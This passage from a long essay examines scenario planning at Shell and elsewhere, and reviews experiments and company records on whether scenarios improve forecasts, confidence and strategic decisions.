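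A scenario's probability can also be ambiguous. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its AI panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out that the survey had instead asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. A later wording, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), correctly refers to the share of panelists.

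Forecasters also doubt whether scenario writers can pick informative signs. Growth above 10% would be a striking sign of a triumphant China, but if it is very unlikely even in that scenario, analysts will learn very little from asking about it, because the answer will almost certainly be no. Fildes cites a study of the Syrian refugee crisis in which people who wrote better scenarios did not make more accurate forecasts, so the two may be separate skills.

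The journal *Foresight* reprinted the proposal in 2021 with six commentaries. Several commentators thought that the deepest uncertainties perhaps cannot be quantified. Tetlock and Scoblic answered them in the next issue with *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021). The superforecasters' record is a good reply to this objection for near-term signs, but not for the links between the signs and the scenarios. In the example, anyone can score a forecast of the sign after a year, but the 0.6 and 0.2 that connect it to A and B remain a matter of judgment.

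According to Fildes, the commentators accepted that superforecasters are better than other people but thought their advantage "too slight to make the difference". For a single sign, the effect is indeed small. If better forecasters correctly raise the chance of the sign from 32% to 40%, the probability of A rises only from 30% to 33%. Several independent signs, or one that separates A from B more sharply, would have more effect, so a team probably gains more from choosing better signs than from hiring slightly better forecasters. Fildes suggests using superforecasters more modestly, to check each scenario against events as they unfold and help eliminate those that no longer fit.

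### Reperception or monitoring

Wack wanted managers to see something they had missed. Forecasts on a list of signs serve a different purpose, helping managers judge which of the futures they have already described is getting closer. A crowd of oil executives forecasting in 1971 would probably have shared the industry's belief in plentiful oil, and their forecasts would have made that belief look safer.

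But choosing the signs can change minds. If they had chosen signs, managers who believed in Shell's three-miracles scenario would have had to say how much new oil they expected explorers to find by 1974, and a poor result would have been hard to explain away. Many of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said the exercise made them think in new ways. This is encouraging, but people often speak well of an exercise they have just taken part in, and neither CSET nor the institute tested whether anyone's mental model had changed.

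A second trial at CSET shows a limit of forecasts. CSET asked 17 experts and policymakers about the future relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Some expected it to improve, while others expected it to stay the same or get worse. The two groups' forecasts differed most clearly on three statistics, and a crowd of nearly 400 forecasters sided with the less hopeful group on all three. But nearly half of the hopeful group believed that a stronger technology industry would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group did. A forecast of the industry's revenue could not settle this disagreement, because it was about what the revenue would cause.

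*All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* similarly argues that lists of conditional questions can miss a disagreement between people who see the world differently. It suggests borrowing another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. That is closer to what Wack wanted, since it makes a person reason for a while within someone else's view.

The combined method therefore allows for reperception when a team writes its scenarios, and again if a surprise makes it rewrite them. The rewrite is easy to skip, because rebuilding a set of scenarios can take months while updating a number takes minutes. To guard against this, a team can decide in advance which events will require it to rethink its scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends such triggers for governments. One trigger is AI systems completing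 several-week software projects on their own, at which point planners would have to revise the assumptions behind any scenario in which advanced AI arrives late.

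## Whether scenarios improve judgment or only move it

Wack considered a scenario successful when managers came to see the world differently. A forecaster would also ask whether they saw it more accurately. Researchers can find out whether scenarios change people's judgments by questioning them before and after, but they need a separate standard to tell whether the new judgments are better.

Suppose a port manager thinks there is a 30% chance that traffic through her port will fall over the next ten years. She reads a scenario about regional trade blocs and raises her estimate to 50%. Her judgment has moved, but it has improved only if 50% is nearer the truth. One outcome can't show whether it is, but a record of many such judgments could. Some mistakes can be found without waiting for outcomes. If she also gives a 70% chance to traffic holding steady or growing, at least one of her estimates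 is too high. An exercise that led her to notice this would improve her judgment in one respect, whatever happens to the port.

### Ranges and confidence

People tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Ranges that someone is 90% sure of should contain the true figure nine times in ten, but most people's ranges are too narrow to do so. Scenario planners have often hoped that a set of contrasting futures would correct this overconfidence.

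*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managerial judgment. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker asked MBA students to choose a strategic issue, forecast figures that mattered to it, such as a profit margin or market share, and put a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People tend to leave out extreme outcomes, but the conjunction error makes a detailed story seem likelier than it should, so they take those outcomes more seriously. However, nothing guarantees that the two biases are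 the same size, and a vivid story could also widen a range that was already wide enough.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 psychology undergraduates one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast quantities such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident than those who had read none. Those who had read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who had read one.

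Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement: only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and the MBA students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two experiments also measured different things. A student who expects a profit margin between 2% and 12% may be more confident in that range than a classmate who expects 6% to 8%, so wider ranges and higher confidence can occur together. Kuhn and Sniezek measured uncertainty and confidence separately for this reason, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty but not their confidence.

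Neither result shows that judgment improved. Wider ranges are better only if the old ones were too narrow, and only until they contain the true figure as often as the person says they will. Higher confidence is better only if the forecasts are accurate enough to justify it.

The third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, provides clearer evidence of improvement. Using scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to judge the same option differently when it is described differently. For example, a manager might approve a plan that "keeps 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "loses 400 of 600". Both describe the same plan, so at least one of the answers must be a mistake, however the plan turns out. But a manager who gives the same answer to both can still be wrong. The students also rated their own decisions as better, which is weaker evidence.

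### Freight experts

Phadnis and colleagues wanted to test people who make such decisions for a living, so they ran three workshops for American transport agencies that had to decide what to build for the next 30 years. The agencies hand-picked the participants, who were typically heads of freight companies, transport executives at large firms and government planners. The agencies had told them their advice would inform real plans.

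Each expert first answered an online questionnaire about possible investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports. For each investment, the experts said whether the agency should make it and how sure they were. The researchers then grouped the experts by type of organization and randomly assigned each expert within a group to one of three or four scenarios. This stratified random sampling gave every scenario a similar mix of people.

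The experts read a brochure about their scenario before the workshop. On the day, they watched a fictional newscast from November 2, 2037, and discussed what the region would need in that world. Each expert then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments, vetoed one to three of them as wasteful, and answered the questionnaire again. After lunch they watched the newscasts from all the scenarios, heard what the other groups had decided, and answered the questionnaire for the last time.

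At the Washington State Department of Transportation, the experts gave 343 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair given before the workshop and the other after seeing all the scenarios. In 189 pairs (55.1%), the expert's recommendation, confidence in it or both had changed. At an ocean port, the same was true of 198 of 285 pairs (69.5%).

Yet overall confidence stayed about the same. In the port study, average confidence was 0.81 both before and after, on a scale from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). In Washington, experts gave the highest level of confidence to 158 judgments before the workshop and 157 after it. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports that 51 judgments dropped from the highest level and 50 rose to it. Five experts who had been sure the state should invest in cargo airports in its western half became less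 sure or changed their minds. Six who had opposed investing in the Columbia and Snake river waterways, or had supported it with little confidence, became sure the state should do it.

The average could stay at 0.81 whether the workshop improved the experts' judgment or made it worse. Their judgment improved if they gained confidence in the sound investments and lost it in the poor ones. It will take decades to find out which investments were sound, and even then nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without them.

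### Following the scenario

The researchers also looked at how the experts' views changed after they worked with only one scenario. The researchers used the points and vetoes to classify each investment as useful, wasteful or neither in that scenario. At the port, the experts changed 288 of 404 judgments at this stage, in the following directions.

| How the investment fared in the scenario | Changed judgments | More favorable | Less favorable |
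|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |
| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |

Views tended to follow the scenario, though far from perfectly. More than a third of the changes about useful investments went against them.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some of the changes might have happened without any scenario. People seldom answer a long questionnaire the same way twice, and a day of talking to others in the industry could change anyone's mind. The port study recorded more changes than the Washington one, but it also measured confidence on a seven-point scale instead of a four-point one, so it could pick up smaller fluctuations.

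Chance fluctuation can't easily explain the pattern in the table, though, because it would not favor the investments that did well in a particular scenario. But the scenario is not the only possible cause. The votes that classified an investment as useful included the expert's own and those of colleagues who had just explained their reasons. An expert who had given a rail line 20 poker chips may have wanted to be consistent when answering the questionnaire about it an hour later.

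But if the scenario was the cause, an executive who drew a world of booming trade would tend to favor investments that suited it, and she would have tended to favor something else if she had drawn a different scenario. The draw contained no information about the next 30 years. So if two equally well-informed experts work with different scenarios and then give opposite advice about the same rail line, their views have moved, but nothing in the experiment suggests that either view has improved.

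The experts may still have learned something. One who had never considered what would happen to a port if trade became regional now has an answer, and it may be right. That is a reason to change her advice a little, in proportion to how likely such a future is. But nothing in the workshop helped her judge that likelihood. She was asked to immerse herself in one future and then say what the agency should do in the real one.

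The scenarios had the least effect on the most confident experts. After working with a scenario, the port's experts changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain of, compared with 71% of judgments overall. The Washington study had a similar result. Part of this may be due to how the researchers measured change, because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become more favorable to it. The result is still discouraging for anyone who shares Wack's aim, since he most wanted to reach managers who were sure that the future would resemble the past.

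### Keeping options open

Seeing all the scenarios should balance the influence of any one of them. In a third workshop, at the U.S. Department of Transportation, 27 experts chose among four ways to fund each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible was to pay for specific projects immediately. More flexible options set money aside and left the details for later. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. Support for allocating money to particular regions, but not yet to particular projects, rose from 12% to 23%.

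*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) found a similar result by comparing two groups. Both used a computer program to explore a large set of possible decisions, but one group saw the future presented as scenarios and the other as forecasts. The groups explored the options in much the same way but made different choices. People given scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which perform reasonably well across the whole range of possible futures. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

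This is the kind of effect van der Heijden hoped for, and it is more favorable to scenarios than anything in the confidence studies. An expert who discovers that the future is less certain than she thought has good reason to keep her options open.

But flexibility has drawbacks. If a bridge needs replacing in every scenario, holding the money in a regional fund only delays the work. Phadnis and colleagues note that American engineers had recently graded the country's roads as poor, which might explain why half the choices still favored immediate projects. A robust strategy likewise gives up some gain in the more likely futures to protect against the worst ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the worst futures are, which people may overestimate after reading a vivid account of them.

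### Splitting up Quebec

Tetlock tested this possibility during his long study of expert predictions. Around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. According to Collins's review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into more detailed scenarios, which combined factors such as separatist success in elections, the referendum result, an economic downturn and how bitter the dispute became. The probabilities the experts gave these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average.

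The unpacking effect is the rise in total judged probability when one outcome is split into several described ways it could happen. Each description brings to mind reasons why events might take that course. The forecaster judges each possibility on its merits and does not lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

The effect was greatest among the people who were otherwise the best forecasters. Tetlock placed his experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it to everything, to "foxes", who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes predicted more accurately and changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, they moved 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs moved only 19% as far. But in the exercise on Canada, the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09, apparently because the openness that usually helped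 them made them take every story seriously.

Scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 100%, a common remedy, doesn't undo the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fox first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. She then reads six ways it could break up and gives each 15%, and two ways it could stay together and gives each 45%. Each group adds up to 90%, for a total of 180%. Dividing everything by 1.8 leaves the chance of a break-up at 50%, up from her original 20%. Most of the increase came from the number of break-up stories she read. Canada did not break up, so her Brier score would go from 0.04 to 0.25, no better than that of someone who knows nothing.

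In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level after this adjustment. Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes without opening the hedgehogs' minds.

Splitting up an outcome can also correct the tendency to underestimate events that can happen in many ways, so a rise in a single probability doesn't show whether judgment improved. But someone's probabilities for all the possible outcomes should add up to 1, and a total of 2.09 is more than twice that.

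Neither Wack nor van der Heijden asked managers to put probabilities on scenarios, so their clients would never have written down such a total. But they could still have made the same error in their heads. A manager who finds each of three crises more likely after reading about it, but writes down no probabilities, can't spot the error by checking their total.

### Tests with a known answer

Laboratory experiments can avoid the long wait for an outcome by setting the right answer in advance. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) did this in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, with 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets and forecast sales for the next week. The researchers had generated the sales at random around a fixed average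 of 125 units, so the best forecast was 125 for every product.

One group saw only the sales figures. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and a favorable economy, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

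On average, the students without scenarios missed the right answer by 17 units, those with mild scenarios by 24, and those with strong scenarios by 23. A commercial forecasting program missed it by 11. The students also had to divide limited production capacity between the products, and those who had read scenarios made worse plans. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Nearly all the students in every group greatly underestimated how much sales varied from week to week.

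Goodwin and colleagues explained what had probably gone wrong. People tend to treat the latest figure in a random series as the start of a trend, and the scenarios strengthened this tendency. In the steadier series, each extra unit of sales in the last week raised the students' forecasts by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 with them. After a good last week, the students seem to have believed the optimistic story, which agreed with what they already thought, and discounted the pessimistic one. After a bad week, they seem to have done the opposite.

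The scenarios did harm in this experiment, but they could not have helped. The sales figures were random numbers unrelated to the stories, so students would have done best to ignore the stories. In a real company, a dispute with a supplier would matter, and a forecaster who had not heard about it would be at a disadvantage. The result is more a warning about how people use a pair of opposed stories than an estimate of how scenarios affect business forecasts.

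Other experiments had similarly worrying results. According to Goodwin and colleagues, Schnaars and Topol found in 1987 that optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayım Yazal and Gonul gave people past figures and a model's forecasts, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Goodwin and colleagues report that confidence rose here too. Fildes finds this experiment disturbing because people's forecasts depended on which scenarios they had read.

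A second scenario may even strengthen the effect of the first. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast what would follow if a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen a scenario describing the opposite future made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. The second scenario should have made no difference, since what would happen in a boom does not depend on whether someone has also described a slump. So a planner can't assume that an optimistic story and a pessimistic one will cancel out.

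### Forty-five minutes of training

The best evidence that working with scenarios can improve judgment comes from an experiment in the first year of the forecasting contest that the Good Judgment Project won. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report it in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or no training. The volunteers then spent the year forecasting real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. Of the questions they forecast, 85 closed in time for scoring.

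The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of a question. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is still better.

| Forecasters | Week | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | First | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone | Last | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Shown others' forecasts | First | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
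| Shown others' forecasts | Last | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In teams | First | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Last | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training made forecasters more accurate than no training, and probability training made them more accurate still. Scenario training helped most early on, when forecasters had the least information. In teams, the benefit had disappeared by the final week.

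Here the word "improved" is justified, because people were randomly assigned to receive the training or go without it, and their forecasts were checked against events. It is harder to say which part of the training caused the improvement. The scenario training encouraged people to imagine more futures and explore their assumptions, which van der Heijden would have recognized. But it also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and to make sure that the probabilities of separate outcomes did not add up to more than 1, a rule Tetlock's experts broke in their forecasts about Quebec. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) adds that the training had people consider a best and a worst case and then give a range with a 95% chance of containing the outcome.

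From the second year, the project combined the two kinds of training in one module. Over four years, the training, which changed along the way, made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of people without it. Chang and colleagues call for research into which parts of the training helped most. Until then, the result is better evidence for combining scenarios with probabilities than for using scenarios alone. The questions also stayed open for about three months on average, a much shorter time than most scenarios cover.

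### Is this what Wack meant?

Someone who has run scenario projects could object that hardly any of this research resembles a real project. The Turkish business students read two short paragraphs about a fictional phone. Wack's team worked on Shell's managers for several years, and van der Heijden wanted people to spend months on their own scenarios.

The freight workshops come closer, because the researchers held a symposium, surveyed people in the industry and revised their drafts before settling on four scenarios. But the participants did not write the scenarios, used them for only a day, and were not accountable for what they recommended. Phadnis and colleagues accept that a company that works with scenarios continually might see a different effect.

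Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios found them more plausible and became less overconfident. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2019), Wicke, Dhami and colleagues had 40 students at a Turkish university write scenarios in December 2015 about what would happen if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The government decided to do this a few weeks later, so the researchers could compare the scenarios with what happened.

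The students produced 135 scenarios in sessions of less than two hours. Nearly all were free of contradictions, and the researchers rated over half of them highly for plausibility. Nobody had asked for forecasts, but the students' first scenarios alone contained 176, and on average about 45% of each student's forecasts came true within six months. That rate is hard to judge because most of the forecasts were vague, few could have been given a Brier score, and no other group made forecasts without writing scenarios first. Fildes cites Wicke and colleagues for a comparison between the quality of scenarios and the accuracy of forecasts, but they do not report one. They found only that students who made many forecasts were no more or less accurate than those who made few.

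A stronger form of the objection concerns what the experiments measured. Wack wanted managers to discover options they had never considered. The freight questionnaire listed the same 15 or 16 investments each time, so an expert who thought of a better one could not record it. A scenario may lead a company to an excellent new strategy while hardly changing the managers' ratings of the old ones. Phadnis and colleagues suggest recording people's reasons or mapping their thinking, which could show a change of mental model even when the recommendation stays the same.

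All this weakens the experiments as evidence against Wack and van der Heijden, but it isn't evidence for them. A longer process gives people more time to learn, but also more time to become attached to a mistaken story. Anyone who dismisses the unfavorable results because the exercises were short must also dismiss the freight experts' new interest in flexibility, which came from a one-day workshop. In 2004, eleven years after his own experiments, Schoemaker still called the evidence that scenario planning is useful "anecdotal".

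A study that met the objection would randomly assign some organizations to write their own scenarios over several months. The rest would spend as long discussing strategy with an equally good facilitator, because otherwise any benefit might come from the time and attention. Before and after, everyone would estimate how likely certain events were to happen by given dates, list the strategies they thought worth considering, and answer questions about their own business that can already be answered, such as how long its cash would last if its largest customer left. Judges who did not know which organizations had used scenarios would then assess the new strategies, soon afterwards and again some years later.

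Such a study would have to be large, because each organization counts as one case, however many of its managers take part. Suppose 30% of organizations would find a valuable new strategy without scenarios and 50% would find one with them. The researchers would need about 90 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Van der Heijden's consultancy unit at Shell, which had about 40 clients, could have tried a smaller version by drawing lots to decide which clients went first and comparing those clients with the ones still waiting. With 20 in each group, it could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 70%.

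## What counts as success, and whether failure could be noticed

When the oil price shot up in late 1973, people at Shell congratulated the planners on getting it right. The planners thought of themselves as personal trainers, and a member of the scenario team, quoted by Wilkinson and Kupers, remembered that they all answered, "No, wrong. We're not forecasters."

A personal trainer can at least time a client over a mile. Scenario planners could use five comparable checks, each more demanding than the one before:

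1. Participants say they learned something.
2. Their mental models, or their conversations about strategy, measurably change.
3. The organization makes different decisions.
4. It notices changes in the world, and responds to them, sooner.
5. It does better than it would have done without scenarios.

Planners seldom say which of these they are promising. In *Scenario Planning in Organizations*, Chermack collected leading writers' definitions of scenario planning, tried to work out what result each one implied, and found the results generally vague. Napier Collyns, one of Wack's colleagues, called a scenario "an imaginative leap into the future". The only result Chermack could extract from this was an imagined future, which a team has as soon as it finishes writing. Under de Geus's definition, the people who use the scenarios must also change their mindset, so a team could finish its scenarios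 and still fail.

### What participants say

The easiest check is to ask people. Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business describes a year-long exercise at Sasol, a South African energy company, in which managers throughout the company helped write and publish a scenario book. The managers said they were taking risks more confidently and seeing their options more clearly. Kleiner added that it was too early to know whether Sasol's results would improve.

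Such answers suffer from self-report bias, meaning that people's descriptions of themselves differ systematically from what an observer would find. Someone who has given a year to a project wants it to have been worthwhile, may not want to disappoint the people who ran it, and may also be wrong about herself. Taking risks more confidently is good only if the risks are worth taking, and in several of the controlled tests of judgment, scenarios raised confidence without improving accuracy.

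At a party for the thirtieth anniversary of Shell's scenarios, Kleiner heard planners complain that the method had shrunk to a workshop of three or four days. People left feeling that their thinking had expanded, then went back to business as usual. They would presumably have rated the workshop highly, so their ratings would not have revealed this failure.

Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz as evidence that the practice works. The survey found that formal foresight, which includes scenarios, helped companies perceive change, respond to it, learn, and influence other organizations. The survey is more systematic than anecdotes, but its results still depend on how well companies can judge their own foresight.

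### Whether minds change

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the same questions before the scenario work and again at the end. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) did this with 170 people from ten American organizations in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*. Both times, participants rated 25 statements about how they make decisions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). So did a comparison group of 44 people who did no scenario work. The table gives the average ratings.

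| Style of decision | Scenarios: before | Scenarios: after | Comparison: before | Comparison: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (logical, step by step) | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive (trusting hunches) | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeking advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant (putting decisions off) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous (deciding in a hurry) | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

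These changes are large and match an earlier study by Chermack and Nimon. Bodin and colleagues had predicted the direction of all five, so the results could have proved them wrong.

The comparison group is less useful than it appears, because its members volunteered and differed from the scenario participants. Of its 44 members, 18 had been with their organization more than ten years, compared with 11 of the 87 scenario participants who gave this information. The two groups also started far apart on the rational style. People with an unusually high first score tend to score lower the second time, whatever happens in between, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the scenario participants ended up below the comparison group.

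A bigger worry is that participants could guess the expected answer. They had spent several workshops learning that nobody can calculate the future, and then had to say whether they make decisions logically or by instinct. Bodin and colleagues list this risk among their study's limitations.

Even if the change was real, it was not clearly an improvement. One statement in the rational group is about double-checking sources to get the facts right. Bodin and colleagues welcomed the lower ratings as a move away from linear thinking, but an employer might be alarmed that its managers had become less careful about facts. The questionnaire can show that people describe themselves differently, but not that they understand their industry better.

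Chermack and other colleagues have used similar surveys to study mental models and the quality of strategic conversation, and found that participants' answers changed too. Recording strategy meetings before and after the scenario work would test the effect on conversation more directly. Judges who didn't know which meetings came first could count the options and objections people raised, and note which affected the outcome.

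Van der Heijden wrote that Shell valued better strategic conversation even when nobody could trace its effect on performance. This was an honest response to the lack of evidence, but it made the conversation an end in itself, which is odd for a company that pays for it to make better decisions.

### Whether decisions change

The most detailed claims about decisions at Shell come from Michael Jefferson, who joined as chief economist in January 1974, worked on the scenario team for five years and kept the scenario booklets. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls that the team influenced decisions mainly by curbing misplaced optimism. When the chemicals business was considering a major expansion in the mid-1970s, he says, he convinced its planners that the encouraging signs came from customers restocking, not from a general market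 recovery.

In 1981 senior managers wanted Shell's refining planners to come up with reasons to expand. Jefferson, who was then planning for Europe, talked them out of it with a scenario called "Hard Times", in which a sharp rise in the oil price led eventually to a fall. This is close to an ideal example of a scenario changing minds, because it has a date, a particular scenario, and managers who had been leaning the other way, but it comes from Jefferson's account of his own success.

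Another of Jefferson's examples is weaker. He says that scenario work supplied much of the rationale for replacing Soviet crude oil at Shell's Swedish refinery. But he also says that the Soviet sellers sent their tankers early or late, depending on where they thought the price was going, regardless of the refinery's schedule. That would have been a reason to replace the Soviet crude even without the scenario work.

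Historians disagree about how much the early scenarios mattered. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook doubts that they affected Shell's operations and sees the method more as a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull answers that Wack's papers show his forecasts influenced the company. The papers are good evidence of the decision to warn governments, but they can't show how many refineries Shell would have built without the scenarios.

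The early scenarios, one of which had coal and nuclear power taking business from oil, also influenced an investment Shell came to regret. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new type of nuclear reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought it out. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's former head of planning, later said the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in the company's investments in coal and nuclear power.

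This was partly foreseeable. Jefferson says that even in 1971 some people saw clear warnings about long construction times, safety and the difficulty of connecting reactors to the grid. Yet anyone who judged scenario planning only by counting changed decisions, or the Shell managers who had come to see a future beyond oil, would have to record the purchase as a success.

### Whether Shell noticed sooner

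The planners' reputation rests on the claim that they foresaw the 1973 rise in oil prices. They did expect trouble over oil, but the price went far beyond their written scenarios. Jefferson's booklets show that in January 1973 the highest price in any scenario was $6.15 a barrel, in the one called "Energy Crisis". Kleiner's strategy+business profile says the planners were warning colleagues in 1972 and early 1973 of a price as high as $10, and that the price reached $13 by 1975. They may have said $10 in meetings, but the written scenarios are better evidence than later memories.

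The gap hardly matters for Wack's purpose, because managers who understood why producers would hold back oil were better prepared whatever the price. It matters more to an engineer choosing what to build, because an oil field that loses money at $6 may be very profitable at $13.

Accounts of the second oil shock conflict more sharply. Kleiner lists the 1979 price rise among the events that scenarios warned Shell about. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland, whom he calls incorrigible optimists, paid too little attention to growing risks in the Middle East. In March 1976 Jefferson had what he admits was only a hunch that opposition to the Shah of Iran would end in his overthrow, and only one other member of the team took it seriously. Wack and Newland were more drawn to "A New Belle Epoque", a 1974 scenario named after a period of peace and prosperity before the First World War.

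Jefferson clearly has old arguments to settle, but both accounts may contain some truth, because Shell's scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Whether Shell "noticed" depends on how generously one reads it. By 2013 its planners had produced 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios, besides many narrower ones, and some sentence in them will fit almost any later event. A fairer test is whether the warning was prominent enough for someone to act on it.

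Response times are easier to check. Shell's planners used a model of the world's energy system to study a deep recession, and presented scenarios of recession and recovery to the executive committee within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. But Wilkinson and Kupers also say that the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident did not fit the model. Nobody has published the dates on which other oil companies' boards first discussed a recession, so we can't tell whether "within days" was unusually fast.

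The historian Keetie Sluyterman thinks Shell was perhaps faster than other companies to notice changes in markets and culture, such as the rise of China. Sluyterman wrote a volume of the company's official history, and Andersson notes in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell paid the historians who wrote it. Andersson accepts that the history includes some criticism but says it played that criticism down. Sluyterman may still be right, but an outsider's comparison of several companies' records would be more convincing.

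### Whether Shell did better

In a history of forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says that its 1973 scenarios brought financial gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. To check this, we would need to know what Shell would have done without the scenarios. It would surely have cancelled some refineries anyway once the embargo began, so the scenarios can be credited only with the savings from acting earlier or cutting more.

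One way to estimate this is to compare Shell with its rivals. In the late 1960s *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies because its finances were relatively weak, and Kleiner says the energy crisis scenarios helped it become one of the industry's two leaders. The other was Exxon, and he doesn't suggest that Exxon owed its rise to scenarios. He also says Shell often seemed to ignore the warnings in its own scenarios. He thinks heeding them might have saved it from some very expensive failed investments, and from the public anger in 1995 over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil storage facility, in the deep Atlantic.

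Wilkinson and Kupers, who know the Shell record as well as anyone and are sympathetic to the method, conclude that there are "no solid examples" of the company anticipating developments better than others. They think its narrower scenarios, such as those about a single country or investment, created value directly, while the famous global ones created it only indirectly. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though they give no figures for the narrower scenarios either.

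Several researchers have instead looked for the effect across many companies. *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) describes two exploratory studies, one of water companies and one of IT consultancies, which had mixed results. In any study that compares companies at one moment, good performance may lead to scenario planning rather than result from it. A profitable company can afford a planning department, and one that is losing money may close its own, so scenario planners would tend to work for successful companies even if they contributed nothing.

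Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) partly avoided this in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* by measuring companies' foresight in 2008 and their results in 2015. The companies whose foresight matched the needs of their industry were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value grew three times as fast. Profits in 2015 can't have caused foresight in 2008, but good management could have caused both, and a company that was already doing well in 2008 was likely to be doing well in 2015. The study also covered foresight in general, so the benefit may have come from activities other than scenarios.

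Even if scenarios helped Shell, they may not have helped other people. Andersson quotes a 1979 document in which Shell's planners discussed how to overcome resistance to large industrial projects. They recommended involving local residents early, so that the residents would feel they were helping to create their own future. If this worked, Shell would have got its project and the residents would have changed their view of it, which the planners could call reperception. But it would be a success for the residents only if their new view was more accurate than their old one.

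### A team that looked away

In *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) give a rare account of their own failed scenario exercise. They ran it for the leaders of a private company that faced several hard strategic choices, hoping to weaken the managers' attachment to the existing strategy. Instead, the managers put off the decision, passed responsibility to one another, and talked up the strategy they already had.

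Hodgkinson and Wright explained this as defensive avoidance, a concept from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. When people see serious danger in every option and have lost hope of finding a better one, the stress can lead them to avoid deciding. Each scenario threatened the company's long-term survival in some way, and the chief executive's behavior made the avoidance worse.

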